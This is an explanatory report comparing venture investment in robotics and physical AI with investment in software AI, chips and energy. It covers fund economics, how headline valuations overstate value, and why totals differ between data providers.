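# Venture capital in embodied AI: how investment in robotics, chips and energy compares with software AI

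## What embodied AI is and how a start-up gets its price

Embodied artificial intelligence is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a drone or a self-driving car. Investors mostly call it "physical AI". Much of its money comes from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies. In *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, Javaheri (2026), who works for the private-market research firm PitchBook, counted $27.7 billion of venture investment in the field worldwide in 2025, about twice the 2024 figure. Much larger sums go to software AI, which companies sell as a digital service, and investors also back the chip and energy companies that supply both kinds of AI.

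It is hard to judge whether the robot companies are worth their prices without knowing which companies count as embodied AI and what a start-up's "valuation" measures.

### Which companies count

*Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a paper on an engineering congress, defines embodied AI for lay readers as "AI that can do something physical". Examples include driverless taxis, surgical robots and warehouse arms that pick goods out of bins. Software AI includes ChatGPT, Claude, and coding assistants and legal research tools that run on similar models.

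*Physical AI* (2026), a long survey of the field from Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates the gap with the example of picking up a glass. An AI system may explain correctly how to do it and still be unable to judge the glass's weight, notice that it is starting to slip, or adjust the grip. A machine that picks up the glass has to keep sensing, acting, sensing what the action changed, and correcting. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a spilled chemical can't be restored to a saved state the way a simulation can.

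Some researchers count simulated agents that move only through virtual rooms as embodied AI, and count systems with no single body, such as traffic lights that adjust to traffic across a city, as physical AI. In writing about investment, the two terms mostly mean the same thing. Some companies are still hard to classify as either embodied or software AI, mainly those that make self-driving cars, defence drones or robot software.

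A self-driving car meets any technical definition of embodied AI. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists autonomous vehicles first among the types of embodied AI, before drones, industrial robots, robot dogs and humanoids. The difficulty is deciding whether to count them in investment totals. *Bessemer Predicts* (2026), a set of forecasts by Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in the field, puts Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, first in its list of the firm's own holdings. PitchBook's eight robotics segments include none for passenger cars. Waymo's funding rounds run to billions of dollars, so including it can change a total substantially.

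Some defence drones navigate by themselves, while others do little more than follow a pilot's commands, and PitchBook's segment labels don't show which kind a company makes. *Physical AI* argues that a system should show that it can infer, predict, plan or adapt, and that sensors and motors alone are not enough. Investors' categories are looser. Javaheri's 2025 total of $27.7 billion covers much more than humanoids. More than a fifth of it, $6.2 billion, went to uncrewed military and security aircraft, and it also includes Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace and defence parts.

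Some companies sell only the software. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trains robot foundation models, which are large models that learn from many robots and tasks and are meant to control machines they were not built for. Under the strict definition in *Physical AI*, such a model is an enabling part and not a complete system, because it cannot move anything until someone connects it to a machine. The business also resembles software AI because it has no robot factory to pay for. But its developers need real robots to produce training data, which, as Bessemer Venture Partners point out, they cannot scrape from the internet. Customers will also keep paying only if robots that run the model do useful work. PitchBook classifies the company under robotics, which seems the better category for comparing prices.

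### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments. The firm's partners choose which companies to invest in, charge a yearly fee and keep a share of any profit, typically about a fifth. The fund has a fixed life of about ten years. The partners buy most of their stakes in the first few years and then have to turn them into cash through an "exit", usually by selling the company to a bigger one or listing it on a stock exchange.

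A ten-year fund life is short for a robot company. Managers can usually extend a fund by a few years, but WIPO (2020), the UN agency for intellectual property, warned that the limit still makes them less likely to back slow-maturing fields such as robotics, computer hardware and energy. Exits have become slow in general. According to the *2026 Yearbook* (2026) from NVCA, the US venture industry's trade association, the median company that listed in 2025 had raised its first venture money 7.85 years earlier, a record. A fund that made that first investment at the end of its own third year would be almost 11 years old when the company listed.

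A longer wait also lowers an investor's annual return. A stake that grows tenfold in seven years earns about 39% a year, but only about 17% a year if the same growth takes fifteen years. Carta's *VC-Backed Founders Are Signing Up for a Decade or More* concludes that investors need the eventual winners to be much bigger when companies stay private longer.

They have to be big anyway, because most investments lose money. Stanford (2025), in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, another PitchBook analysis, reported that around 80% of venture investments return no more than the original sum, while fewer than 5% return twenty times the money or more.

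Suppose a hypothetical $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, ignoring fees. Sixteen of them return half their cost on average, or $40 million in total. Three return three times their cost, or $45 million. Together these 19 companies return $85 million, which leaves the fund $15 million short of breaking even. To triple its investors' money, the fund needs $215 million from the last company, or 43 times what it paid. If the fund owns 10% of that company at the exit, the company must be worth $2.15 billion.

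If the fund were ten times larger, at $1 billion, and everything else stayed the same, the one winner would have to be worth $21.5 billion. Few companies ever reach that value, so the fund's manager has good reason to pass over a solid business that might one day sell for $500 million and look for one that could take over an industry. Large funds also matter more than they used to. By Stanford's count, funds of $500 million or more hold over half of the money that US venture firms have raised but not yet invested.

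This arithmetic does not explain every investment. NVCA found that hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other investors from outside the venture industry took part in about 30% of US deals in 2025, and that those deals accounted for 83% of the money invested. Such investors may want something besides a return. A chip maker that invests in a robot company, for example, may also hope to sell chips for its robots.

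### How a funding round sets a price

A start-up raises money in rounds, usually a year or more apart, starting with a seed round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. In each round it creates and sells new shares. One investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price, and the others pay the same.

Suppose a robot company has 950 million shares and issues 50 million new ones at $20 each, raising $1 billion. There are now a billion shares, and the buyers own 5% of them. At $20 each, all the shares together come to $20 billion. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised and is the figure newspapers will report as the company's worth. The pre-money valuation, which excludes that cash, is $19 billion.

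The $20 billion valuation comes from investors paying $1 billion for 5% of the company. Nobody paid, or offered, $20 billion for all of it. If a different investor pays $400 million for 1% a year later, the valuation doubles to $40 billion, even though the purchase is much smaller. On a stock exchange, sceptics who own shares can push the price down by selling at any time, whereas the price in a private round comes only from the people who wanted to buy.

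The calculation also works backwards. If a company needs $1 billion and its founders refuse to give up more than 5%, it needs an investor who will accept a valuation of at least $20 billion. A high valuation therefore partly reflects how much cash a business needs, which is a lot in robotics, and how hard its founders can bargain.

Physical Intelligence, for example, raised $600 million in November 2025 at a post-money valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Javaheri. The new investors therefore got about 11% of the company. The pre-money valuation of $4.8 billion was twice the valuation at which the previous round closed.

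### Why the headline figure overstates value

The other shares are usually worth less than the newest one, but the multiplication values them all equally. Venture investors buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common right is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it winds up, the holder gets the investment back before ordinary shareholders get anything. In the standard form, the holder takes either this refund or a proportionate share of the proceeds, whichever is larger. Some investors negotiate for more, such as double their money back, or both the refund and a share of what remains.

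Suppose the new investors in the invented company have the standard form of preference and all other shares are ordinary. If a buyer pays $4 billion for the whole company, the new investors take back their $1 billion instead of 5% of the price, which would be $200 million. That leaves $3 billion for everyone else instead of $3.8 billion. The preference stops mattering once the price passes $20 billion, because 5% is then worth more than $1 billion.

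This can push the headline valuation above what the company is worth without anyone making a mistake or lying. Suppose the company has two equally likely futures: someone buys it for $30 billion, or it fails and its assets sell for $500 million. The new shares bring $1.5 billion if it is bought and take the entire $500 million if it fails. The average is $1 billion, so the investors paid a fair price, ignoring interest. But the whole company is worth the average of $30 billion and $500 million, which is $15.25 billion, so the headline valuation of $20 billion is 31% too high.

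In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017), finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev made this kind of calculation for 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They collected the rights of each class of shares from legal filings, worked out what each class would receive at different exit values, and priced those payoffs with the mathematics traders use for options. Then they solved for the company value at which the newest shares were worth exactly what investors had paid.

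In the 2019 revision of the study, reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were reported at more than double their fair value. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. Almost half of the companies, 65 of 135, had a fair value below $1 billion and so were not unicorns. Some investors had rights well beyond a refund. 30% of the unicorns had agreed to pay their recent investors before all others, and 15% had guaranteed them a return at a stock-market listing.

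The method assumes the newest shares are fairly priced, so the 48% comes entirely from pricing the other shares as if they had the same rights. If the investors also overpaid for their own shares, that error adds to the 48%.

The first model left out future rounds. Most start-ups raise money again, and the next investors usually demand similar rights, which weakens the current investors' protection. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (2021), the two professors' follow-up on 19,000 companies, accounts for these rounds. According to a later abstract of the paper, in a call for papers for fall 2023, ignoring future rounds more than doubles the apparent effect of liquidation preferences. Even after this correction, valuations in the larger sample were 39% above fair value.

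Professional investors also seem to rely too much on the headline valuation. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, a separate study of mutual funds, found that the funds reported their junior start-up shares at 43% above the value estimated by a model of the companies' share classes. The funds had valued these junior shares at nearly the same price as senior ones.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a robot company in 2026, because the unicorn study predates the current boom and the gap depends on each company's terms and prospects. A refund right adds a lot of value when a company could either dominate an industry or end in a fire sale, but almost none when it is nearly certain to sell for more than its last valuation. Many young robot companies seem to be in the first group.

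### Revenue multiples and run-rate revenue

Investors compare the prices of companies of different sizes by their revenue multiples, meaning valuation divided by yearly revenue. If the $20 billion company took in $500 million over the past year, its multiple is 40. An inflated valuation inflates the multiple by the same proportion. If the headline valuation were 48% too high, the correct multiple would be about 27.

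Fast-growing companies often prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. If the same company took in $50 million last month, its run-rate is $600 million and its multiple drops to about 33, with no change in the price. This is reasonable for subscriptions that customers renew, but it works less well for a company that sells machines, where one large delivery can account for most of a quarter's revenue. If the company ships $30 million of robots between January and March, its run-rate is $120 million, even if it has no orders for April.

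Early companies have no meaningful revenue multiple. If a company has no revenue, the multiple can't be calculated. If it is valued at $2 billion and earns $2 million from a pilot project, the multiple is 1,000, mostly because the pilot is so small.

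## How much money goes to robots, chips, energy and software

By every available count, robot companies are raising far more venture money than they did two years ago. It is less clear whether investors have moved money from software to robots, because funding for software AI has also grown enormously. The answer depends largely on how one treats OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Waymo.

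### What each database counts

Start-ups often don't disclose their funding, so nobody has a complete record. Data companies estimate totals from announcements, legal filings and investors' reports, and each has its own rules for assigning companies to industries.

The PitchBook series starts at $4.2 billion in 2019 and reaches Javaheri's total of $27.7 billion in 2025. That total has no segment for driverless passenger cars.

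Crunchbase, a rival data company, put funding for "physical AI", a category that includes Waymo, at $26.4 billion in the first half of 2025, $12 billion in the second half and $47.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its narrower robotics category totaled $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* (November 2026).

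A third data company, CB Insights, counted a record $40.7 billion in funding for robotics in 2025, according to *How AI Took Over 2025 VC*, a summary of the company's annual figures on the blog AI Info Trend. The same blog's *What the 2025 State of AI Report Reveals About Funding* gives CB Insights' total for all AI that year as $225.8 billion. AI funding in the first nine months of 2026 was $495.5 billion, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that uses CB Insights data.

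Other counts cover only part of the field. ION Analytics' *Physical AI draws record capital as investors look beyond software* (2026) uses the deal database Mergermarket, covers only North America and includes acquisitions as well as funding rounds. Vidal and Gupta (2026), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, count only investment in autonomous vehicles. For chips and energy, the most recent figures are the Crunchbase totals in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

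The last column of the table divides each total by the same company's figure for all venture investment worldwide.

| Counted by | What it covers | Period | Total | Share of all venture money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, via Javaheri | Robotics and physical AI, without passenger cars | 2024 | $13.7 billion (851 deals) | 3.5% |
| PitchBook, via Javaheri | The same | 2025 | $27.7 billion (1,009 deals) | 5.5% |
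| CB Insights, via AI Info Trend | Robotics | 2025 | $40.7 billion | 8.7% |
| Crunchbase | Physical AI, with Waymo | 2025 | $38.4 billion | 8.7% |
| Crunchbase | The same | January–June 2026 | $47.4 billion | 9.3% |
| Crunchbase, via Institutional Investor | Robotics only | July–September 2025 | $4.3 billion | 4.4% |
| Crunchbase, via Institutional Investor | The same | July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | 6.2% |
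| Mergermarket, via ION Analytics | Physical AI in North America, with acquisitions | January–March 2026 | $24.2 billion | – |
| S&P Global, via Vidal and Gupta | Autonomous vehicles | 2025 | $10.2 billion (172 deals) | – |
| S&P Global, via Vidal and Gupta | The same | 1 January–28 April 2026 | $23.3 billion (54 deals) | – |
| Crunchbase, via International Business Times | Semiconductors | July–September 2026 | $10 billion or more | 6% or more |
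| Crunchbase, via International Business Times | Energy | July–September 2026 | $10 billion or more | 6% or more |
| CB Insights, via AI Info Trend | All AI | 2025 | $225.8 billion | 48% |
| CB Insights, via Kommersant | All AI | January–September 2026 | $495.5 billion | 71% |

### Why the totals differ

PitchBook and Crunchbase report similar totals for the second half of 2025, $11.7 billion and $12 billion, but for the first half PitchBook counted $15.9 billion and Crunchbase $26.4 billion. Crunchbase probably classified a few very large rounds as physical AI that PitchBook put in another category, because a broader definition should have produced a gap in both halves.

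The total for robotics investment depends on how companies are labelled. The deal lists in CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026), which covers the first quarter of 2026, put Skild AI, a developer of robot foundation models, under robotics. But they put Waymo under taxi services and the naval drone maker Saronic under shipbuilding. Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft, is under internet software, as are Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, and Mind Robotics. A robotics total based on these labels would leave out the roughly $21 billion raised that quarter by the five companies not listed under robotics.

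The databases also disagree about the size of individual rounds. *Venture Pulse* (2026), a quarterly report by the accounting firm KPMG, says Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but CB Insights lists its January round at $7.5 billion. Shield AI's March round is $2 billion in one database and $1.5 billion in another. Big rounds often arrive in instalments or include money that investors had promised earlier. *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a joint publication of PitchBook and NVCA, reports that $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in the second quarter was an earlier commitment.

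Totals for the whole venture market vary as well. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion and CB Insights counted $187.2 billion. KPMG counted $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Crunchbase and CB Insights hardly differ on AI, at $102 billion and $103.3 billion, so nearly all of the gap between them comes from other deals. CB Insights seems to define venture capital more loosely, as its list of the quarter's largest European deals includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

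A sector's share of venture capital is therefore meaningful only if both numbers come from the same data provider. Dividing CB Insights' robotics total by Crunchbase's world total, for instance, would mix two definitions of robotics and two of venture capital.

### Whether money has shifted to robots

Crunchbase's physical AI category is the best one for this question because it includes self-driving cars and its data run to mid-2026. SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) reports worldwide venture funding of $440 billion for 2025 and $510 billion for the first half of 2026. Physical AI companies raised more in those six months than in all of 2025, but their share of the worldwide total rose only slightly, from 8.7% to 9.3%.

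Their share stayed flat because OpenAI and Anthropic took $217 billion, or 43% of all the money. OpenAI, a software company, raised $122 billion in a single round in February 2026. That is more than PitchBook's figures for robotics from 2019 to 2025, which add up to $83.8 billion.

Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the world total for the first half of 2026 falls to $293 billion, and physical AI's share rises to 16.2%. The same calculation for 2025 is less exact. The two companies raised at least $53 billion that year, made up of $40 billion for OpenAI early in the year, according to Struta (2025) of S&P Global, and $13 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). They can't have raised much more than $81 billion, because CB Insights put the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $86.3 billion,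 and at least $5.3 billion of that went to xAI. Without the two companies, physical AI's share in 2025 was therefore between 9.9% and 10.7%. By this measure, its share rose by at least half within a year.

Much of that rise comes from Waymo, which raised $16 billion on 2 February 2026. That is a third of Crunchbase's physical AI total for the half-year, two thirds of Mergermarket's total for the quarter and 69% of S&P's total for autonomous vehicles. CB Insights lists Waymo's owner, Alphabet, among the investors, so part of the money came from its parent company. If Waymo counts as a transport company, as it does in CB Insights' lists, Crunchbase's half-year total drops to $31.4 billion and the increase over the first half of 2025 drops from 80% to 19%.

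| Physical AI's share of venture money (Crunchbase totals) | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies included | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Waymo counted as transport | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic left out | 9.9–10.7% | 16.2% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic left out, Waymo counted as transport | 9.9–10.7% | 10.7% |

The share of money going to robots rose sharply, stayed about the same or fell, depending on which of three companies are counted. The top row is the right one for seeing where the world's venture money goes, because it includes OpenAI's $122 billion. It is a poor guide to what ordinary venture funds prefer, though, because hardly any of them could lead a round of that size, and OpenAI's investors included Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. That is a good reason to leave out the two AI companies, but it applies to Waymo too. The bottom row leaves out all three and shows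 little or no shift to robots by the middle of 2026.

The third quarter of 2026 is easier to compare because Anthropic raised nothing and, by Crunchbase's count, no company raised more than $5 billion. The share of money going to robotics in the narrow sense rose modestly to 6.2%, from 4.4% a year earlier, or from 5.1% if Anthropic's $13 billion is left out of the earlier quarter.

Robotics and software AI both appear to have gained share from the rest of the venture market, such as biotech and finance, at about the same speed. Robotics funding grew 2.3-fold over that year, and so did AI funding as a whole, from $45 billion to $102 billion. Companies outside AI raised about $52 billion in the earlier quarter and $57 billion in the later one. The robotics and AI figures overlap, since many robot companies also count as AI companies, and Crunchbase has since revised AI's share for the earlier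 quarter from 46% to 50%.

Most of the increase in robotics' share of venture money appears to have come in 2025, according to PitchBook's figures. The share rose from 3.5% in 2024 to 5.5% in 2025, helped by several large late-stage rounds that lifted it to 10.4% in the second quarter. In the second half of the year it was about 4.6%.

Software AI still raises far more money in total than robotics. In the first nine months of 2025, Struta counted $73.6 billion in funding for companies that make generative AI, which produces text or images. PitchBook counted $21.8 billion for robotics in the same months.

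### Chips and energy

Semiconductor, energy, robotics, data-centre and aerospace companies each raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase data reported by International Business Times. So chips and energy each drew about as much venture money as robots. The five figures can't safely be added together, because a company that builds chips for data centres may appear in two of them.

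Crunchbase's figures for the third quarter of 2025 are less detailed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported $16.3 billion for all hardware, which covered robotics, semiconductors, quantum computers and data-centre equipment. Subtracting the $4.3 billion for robotics leaves about $12 billion for the other three. A year later, semiconductors and data centres each received more than $10 billion. Unless a very large share of that money was counted in both categories, investment in computing hardware has also grown quickly, perhaps as fast as investment in robotics.

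Energy investment is harder to judge because neither Crunchbase nor PitchBook separates out power for AI. Crunchbase's energy category includes all energy companies, whether or not they plan to supply data centres. PitchBook combines clean energy with ways of cutting carbon emissions in a series that *Climate Tech VC Trends* (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026) calls climate technology. The $10 billion is therefore best read as an upper limit on the investment that AI's demand for electricity might explain, and some of it surely has other causes.

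### Which robots get the money

Defence and security companies, which make weapons and other military equipment, raised $8 billion in 2025, 139% more than the year before. That was 29% of PitchBook's robotics total, the largest share of any category. Industrial robots came next with $5.9 billion, then consumer robots with $5.3 billion. Robot software, including robot foundation models, drew $3.4 billion. Surgical and other medical robots got $1.9 billion.

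Warehouse robots are among the most established commercial uses of the technology, but funding for logistics and warehousing fell by 28.5%, to $1.2 billion. Enthusiasm for defence came at the expense of logistics, according to a headline summary from PitchBook's news service on the company's *Robotics & Physical AI* page.

*State of Robotics 2026* (2026), from F-Prime, a venture firm that invests in robotics, uses PitchBook data but covers only robots built for a particular industry, in the Americas, Europe and Israel. Defence stands out there too, with investment growing sixfold in two years.

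### Bigger rounds, and only slightly more of them

PitchBook counted 19% more robotics deals in 2025 than in 2024, but the amount invested doubled, so the average deal grew from about $16 million to $27 million. Even in the boom year of 2021, the average was below $15 million.

Funding for self-driving vehicles follows the same pattern. Vidal and Gupta counted 54 deals by 28 April 2026, when 32% of the year had passed. That is 31% of the number for all of 2025, so investors were making deals at about the same rate as before. But they had already invested more than twice the 2025 total, and even without Waymo the amount was $7.3 billion, or 71% of that total.

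Construction robotics companies raised about $1.6 billion in 2026 up to 29 October, more than four times the total for 2025, though the number of rounds rose only from 28 in 2025 to 30. Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machinery, announced two of the 2026 rounds, worth $870 million together.

Money in the rest of the venture market is even more concentrated. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 6% of AI deals in the second quarter of 2026 and 89% of the money, according to CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026). In the United States, such rounds made up 87.5% of all venture money in the first half of the year. Unicorns worldwide raised $396.1 billion in 444 deals in the same six months, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026). In all of 2025, they raised $245 billion in 872 deals.

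US venture rounds below $100 million are on course to raise about as much in 2026 as in each of the previous two years, though their share of the total has fallen. Stanford and colleagues put these rounds at 43.8% of US venture money in 2024 (about $94 billion), 33.1% in 2025 (about $106 billion) and 12.5% in the first half of 2026 (about $51 billion). Their share fell because the biggest rounds grew so much, and the figures don't show that this growth drew money away from smaller rounds.

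Funding was also less concentrated in the third quarter. International Business Times reported that a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they took about a third of the money. In the second quarter, 16 companies raised that much and took 53%.

Reports that investors are making fewer deals should be read with caution, because small deals often reach the databases months late. In July 2026 CB Insights (2026) announced that the number of deals had hit a ten-year low, and by its count the third quarter had 23% fewer deals than a year earlier. In April CB Insights had counted 6,599 deals in the first quarter of 2026. The nine-month figures that Kommersant published in October imply that the count for that quarter had grown to roughly 8,500, while the amount invested had changed by only about 2%. Comparing a recent quarter with one from a year earlier therefore exaggerates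 any fall in deals, and some of the 23% drop will probably disappear. The dollar shares are much more reliable because late additions change the amount invested so little.

### Unicorns and other signs of attention

Robotics does better by number of companies than by dollars invested. Institutional Investor reported on 11 November that Crunchbase lists about 75 robotics unicorns that have raised money in the past three years, 45 of which became unicorns in 2026.

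AlgeriaTech's *What Crunchbase actually counted in March* reports that robotics produced six of the month's 37 new unicorns, more than any other field. Three of the six were Chinese. Two of the month's new AI labs also work on models for robots. By May, 11 of the year's 98 new unicorns were robotics companies, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Accounts for More Than a Quarter of 2026's New Unicorns* (2026). That count may not be comparable with the figure of 45 six months later. It comes from the comparison site BestBrokers, which seems to have given each company a single category, so a company that makes AI for robots could have been counted under AI.

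A company can also become a unicorn without raising much money, for example by selling $50 million of new shares at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Forty-five rounds of that size would total $2.25 billion, less than 2% of what OpenAI raised in February. The 45 companies certainly raised more than this, but their number reflects the prices investors accept more than the amount they invest.

Deal counts also make robotics look better funded than it is. According to CB Insights figures reported by AI Info Trend, robotics had the largest share of AI deals in 2025, but companies that build large language models received 41% of the money. Humanoids had more deals than any other technology market CB Insights tracks in both the second and third quarters of 2025 (CB Insights, 2025). Leading took only 23 deals in the second quarter and 17 in the third, because CB Insights divides technology into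 many small markets.

Investors' interest is spreading to physical technology in general. CB Insights rates private companies' health and growth prospects with its Mosaic score. In the first quarter of 2026, chips designed for the type of AI model behind ChatGPT had the highest average score of any market, and CB Insights wrote that momentum was "shifting from software to the physical layer". Software still received most of that quarter's money, with 43% of it going to OpenAI.

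More kinds of investors are also backing robotics. Tiger Global and Coatue, firms best known for their hedge funds, have backed several robot companies, and in November 2026 Tiger Global and an arm of the hedge fund D.E. Shaw joined a $300 million round for Path Robotics, which automates manufacturing work. Across all industries, though, the number of active venture investors fell 10% in the first quarter of 2026 to 9,999, the lowest since 2020. That number, too, will probably rise as late reports come in.

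## The case for robotics

Many of the investors behind this money have published their reasons for investing, and they gain if others agree. Bessemer Venture Partners owns shares in Waymo and nine other companies in the field. Five of the eleven founders and experts it quotes to support its case founded or run one of those companies. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture firm, set out its view in Wang (2026), *Investing in Mind Robotics*, a post announcing its investment in a factory-robot company.

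Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers and also invests in them. In November 2026 it joined a $500 million round for the German company Agile Robots, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (2026). SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that led the round, also holds stakes in Skild AI and the warehouse-robot companies Berkshire Grey and AutoStore, according to TelecomTV's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business by SoftBank Group*. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, calls physical AI the company's "next frontier" in SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business*.

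People who believe in an industry tend to buy shares in it, so these stakes don't make the arguments wrong. But most of the arguments are about whether robots will become a big business. A venture fund also needs the profits to go to start-ups rather than to companies such as Amazon, Tesla and Caterpillar.

### Wages as a market

The most common argument for investing in robotics is that employers spend far more on wages for physical work than on software. If robots can do some of that work for less, employers have reason to spend part of the wage money on them, and even a small share would make robotics one of the world's biggest industries.

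The venture firm Mayfield puts the market at $30 trillion in a post titled *Physical AI* (2026). In a post of the same title (2026), another venture firm, Sapphire Ventures, cites Morgan Stanley's figure of more than $40 trillion a year. One percent of the lower figure would be $300 billion.

Bessemer Venture Partners concludes that robotics is underfunded. It estimates that the robotics market is 30 times as large as worldwide spending on software, yet over five years only 42 robotics companies raised more than $30 million, compared with 745 software companies. Crunchbase lists roughly 75 robotics unicorns, so the figure of 42 looks low. It may cover only young American companies, as another statistic in the same document does.

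The wage totals are probably too high as a measure of the market for robots. Mayfield first describes the $30 trillion as manual, repetitive and hazardous work, but later as the whole labour market, "not just information work". The wages of accountants and programmers are a market for software AI, so they can't count in favour of robots.

A robot's maker does not receive all the wages the robot saves. Suppose a warehouse pays a worker $50,000 a year, and a robot that does the same job costs $15,000 a year to build and run. A maker with no competitors could charge almost $50,000. If several makers sell equally good robots, competition will push the price towards $15,000, and the warehouse or its customers will keep most of the saving. At $15,000, the market for this job is less than a third of the wage.

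Forecasts of customer spending are much lower than the wage totals. Sapphire Ventures quotes a projection that physical AI will grow from about $138 billion in 2026 to more than $500 billion by 2030. That would be very fast growth, but $500 billion is less than 2% of the $30 trillion in wages.

Start-ups will benefit only if their robots, including maintenance and power, cost less than human labour, which Mayfield puts at $15 to $30 an hour. The start-ups must also keep prices well above cost, and big customers must keep buying from them instead of making their own robots.

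Kiva Systems, which made mobile warehouse robots, shows how the last condition can fail. Amazon bought the company in 2012 for $775 million, according to Business Insider's *Meet the 22 investors to know in robotics and physical AI* (2026), and now has more than a million robots in its warehouses. Kiva's investors did well, but any savings on wages since then have gone to Amazon. On a page about its industry and defence investments, Andreessen Horowitz counts Kiva among the few successes of the past two decades. Most robotics companies of that time did worse. One common reason, according to the firm, is that developing and installing the robots cost much more than the wages they replaced.

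### The fall in software shares in early 2026

Robots look more attractive if software looks less safe, and early in 2026 stock market investors seemed to conclude that software was less safe. IGV, a widely held fund of American software shares, lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026).

On 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. Each turns the agent into a specialist in a field such as law, sales or financial analysis, according to Outlook Business' *SaaSpocalypse Explained* (2026). Shares in legal software and publishing companies, including Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, fell first, and the selling then spread to the rest of the industry. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% on 3 February and 0.73% the next day. That was its sixth straight loss,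 and its companies had lost about $830 billion in value since 28 January, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) reported that the losses also reached bonds and loans.

The plug-ins therefore sped up a fall that had already begun. The index reached a low in April, more than 26% below its late-January level, according to Jose (2026) in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*.

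Investors' two main fears were that companies would use AI to write their own applications instead of paying for subscriptions, and that customers would need fewer licences. Most business software costs a fixed amount per user, so an AI agent that does the work of several employees reduces the number of users a customer pays for, however good the product is.

Share prices have since recovered. On 6 October the index reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year. The IGV fund rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October but was still slightly lower than a year before (Ehsan, 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*).

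Ehsan suspects that most of the rebound came from investors paying more for about the same profits, and Jose reports figures that support this. Between the end of March and October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. That raises expected profits by about 6%, which can explain only a small part of the fund's 41% rise, although the fund and the forecast cover somewhat different companies. So the recovery mostly shows that investors are less afraid. One strategist Jose quotes expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

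Yardeni (2026) reported in *US SECTORS CALL* that funds holding cybersecurity companies reached record highs in early December, in a week when technology shares as a whole fell 1.3%. Hardware companies were also affected, with chip shares 21.5% below their average of the previous 200 trading days.

The robotics boom began before software shares fell. Venture funding for robotics doubled in 2025, and SoftBank announced its plan to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB that October. The fall did give robotics investors a striking example of what they were warning about. But a software AI company had frightened investors, so anyone who believed the warning had as much reason to buy shares in Anthropic as in a robot maker.

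### Why hardware might protect a company

AI can now write most code, so a rival, a customer or an AI lab can copy a software product quickly and cheaply. Factories, supplier networks and years of experience with machines in the field take longer and cost more to copy. If this is right, a robot company should be able to keep its customers and profits for longer than a software company can. Investors call this kind of protection a "moat".

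Brian Zhan of Striker Venture Partners, who has backed two developers of robot foundation models, told Business Insider that everyone around him agrees "it's too late to start a company in coding". Barone writes in *robots are winning marathons* that hardware benefits from every advance in AI models without being at risk from them, because it "doesn't get commoditized overnight". Tosh Kojima of DC Advisory told ION Analytics that investors used to consider hardware a risk, but many now see it as a moat.

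Wang also argues that using robots makes them better. The robots record what they do and where they fail, and engineers use these records to improve the model. The better model wins more customers, whose robots produce more records. Mind Robotics, which her firm invested in, can start this cycle early because it tests its robots in the factories of the electric-car maker Rivian. RJ Scaringe founded both companies. Mayfield expects safety certificates and a record of reliability to protect companies too, since a robot's mistakes can injure people.

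A working fleet of robots does seem harder to copy than a program, but if factories, suppliers and field data protect a company from competitors, established manufacturers already have more of them than any start-up. Caterpillar and John Deere are developing machines that drive themselves, and Tesla has turned over part of its car-factory space to its humanoid robot, Optimus. Emma Norchet of the asset manager T. Rowe Price, which has invested in Physical Intelligence, told ION Analytics that she expects Tesla to dominate humanoids. Even Mind Robotics depends on an established manufacturer for its test site.

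Bessemer Venture Partners has published a prediction that is awkward for its own portfolio. Nikita Rudin, who heads the robot-software company Flexion, expects that in five years most robots will come from companies that "haven't even started building robots yet" but know how to manufacture at scale. Bessemer takes this as a reason to look for new companies, but the description fits established carmakers or electronics manufacturers at least as well.

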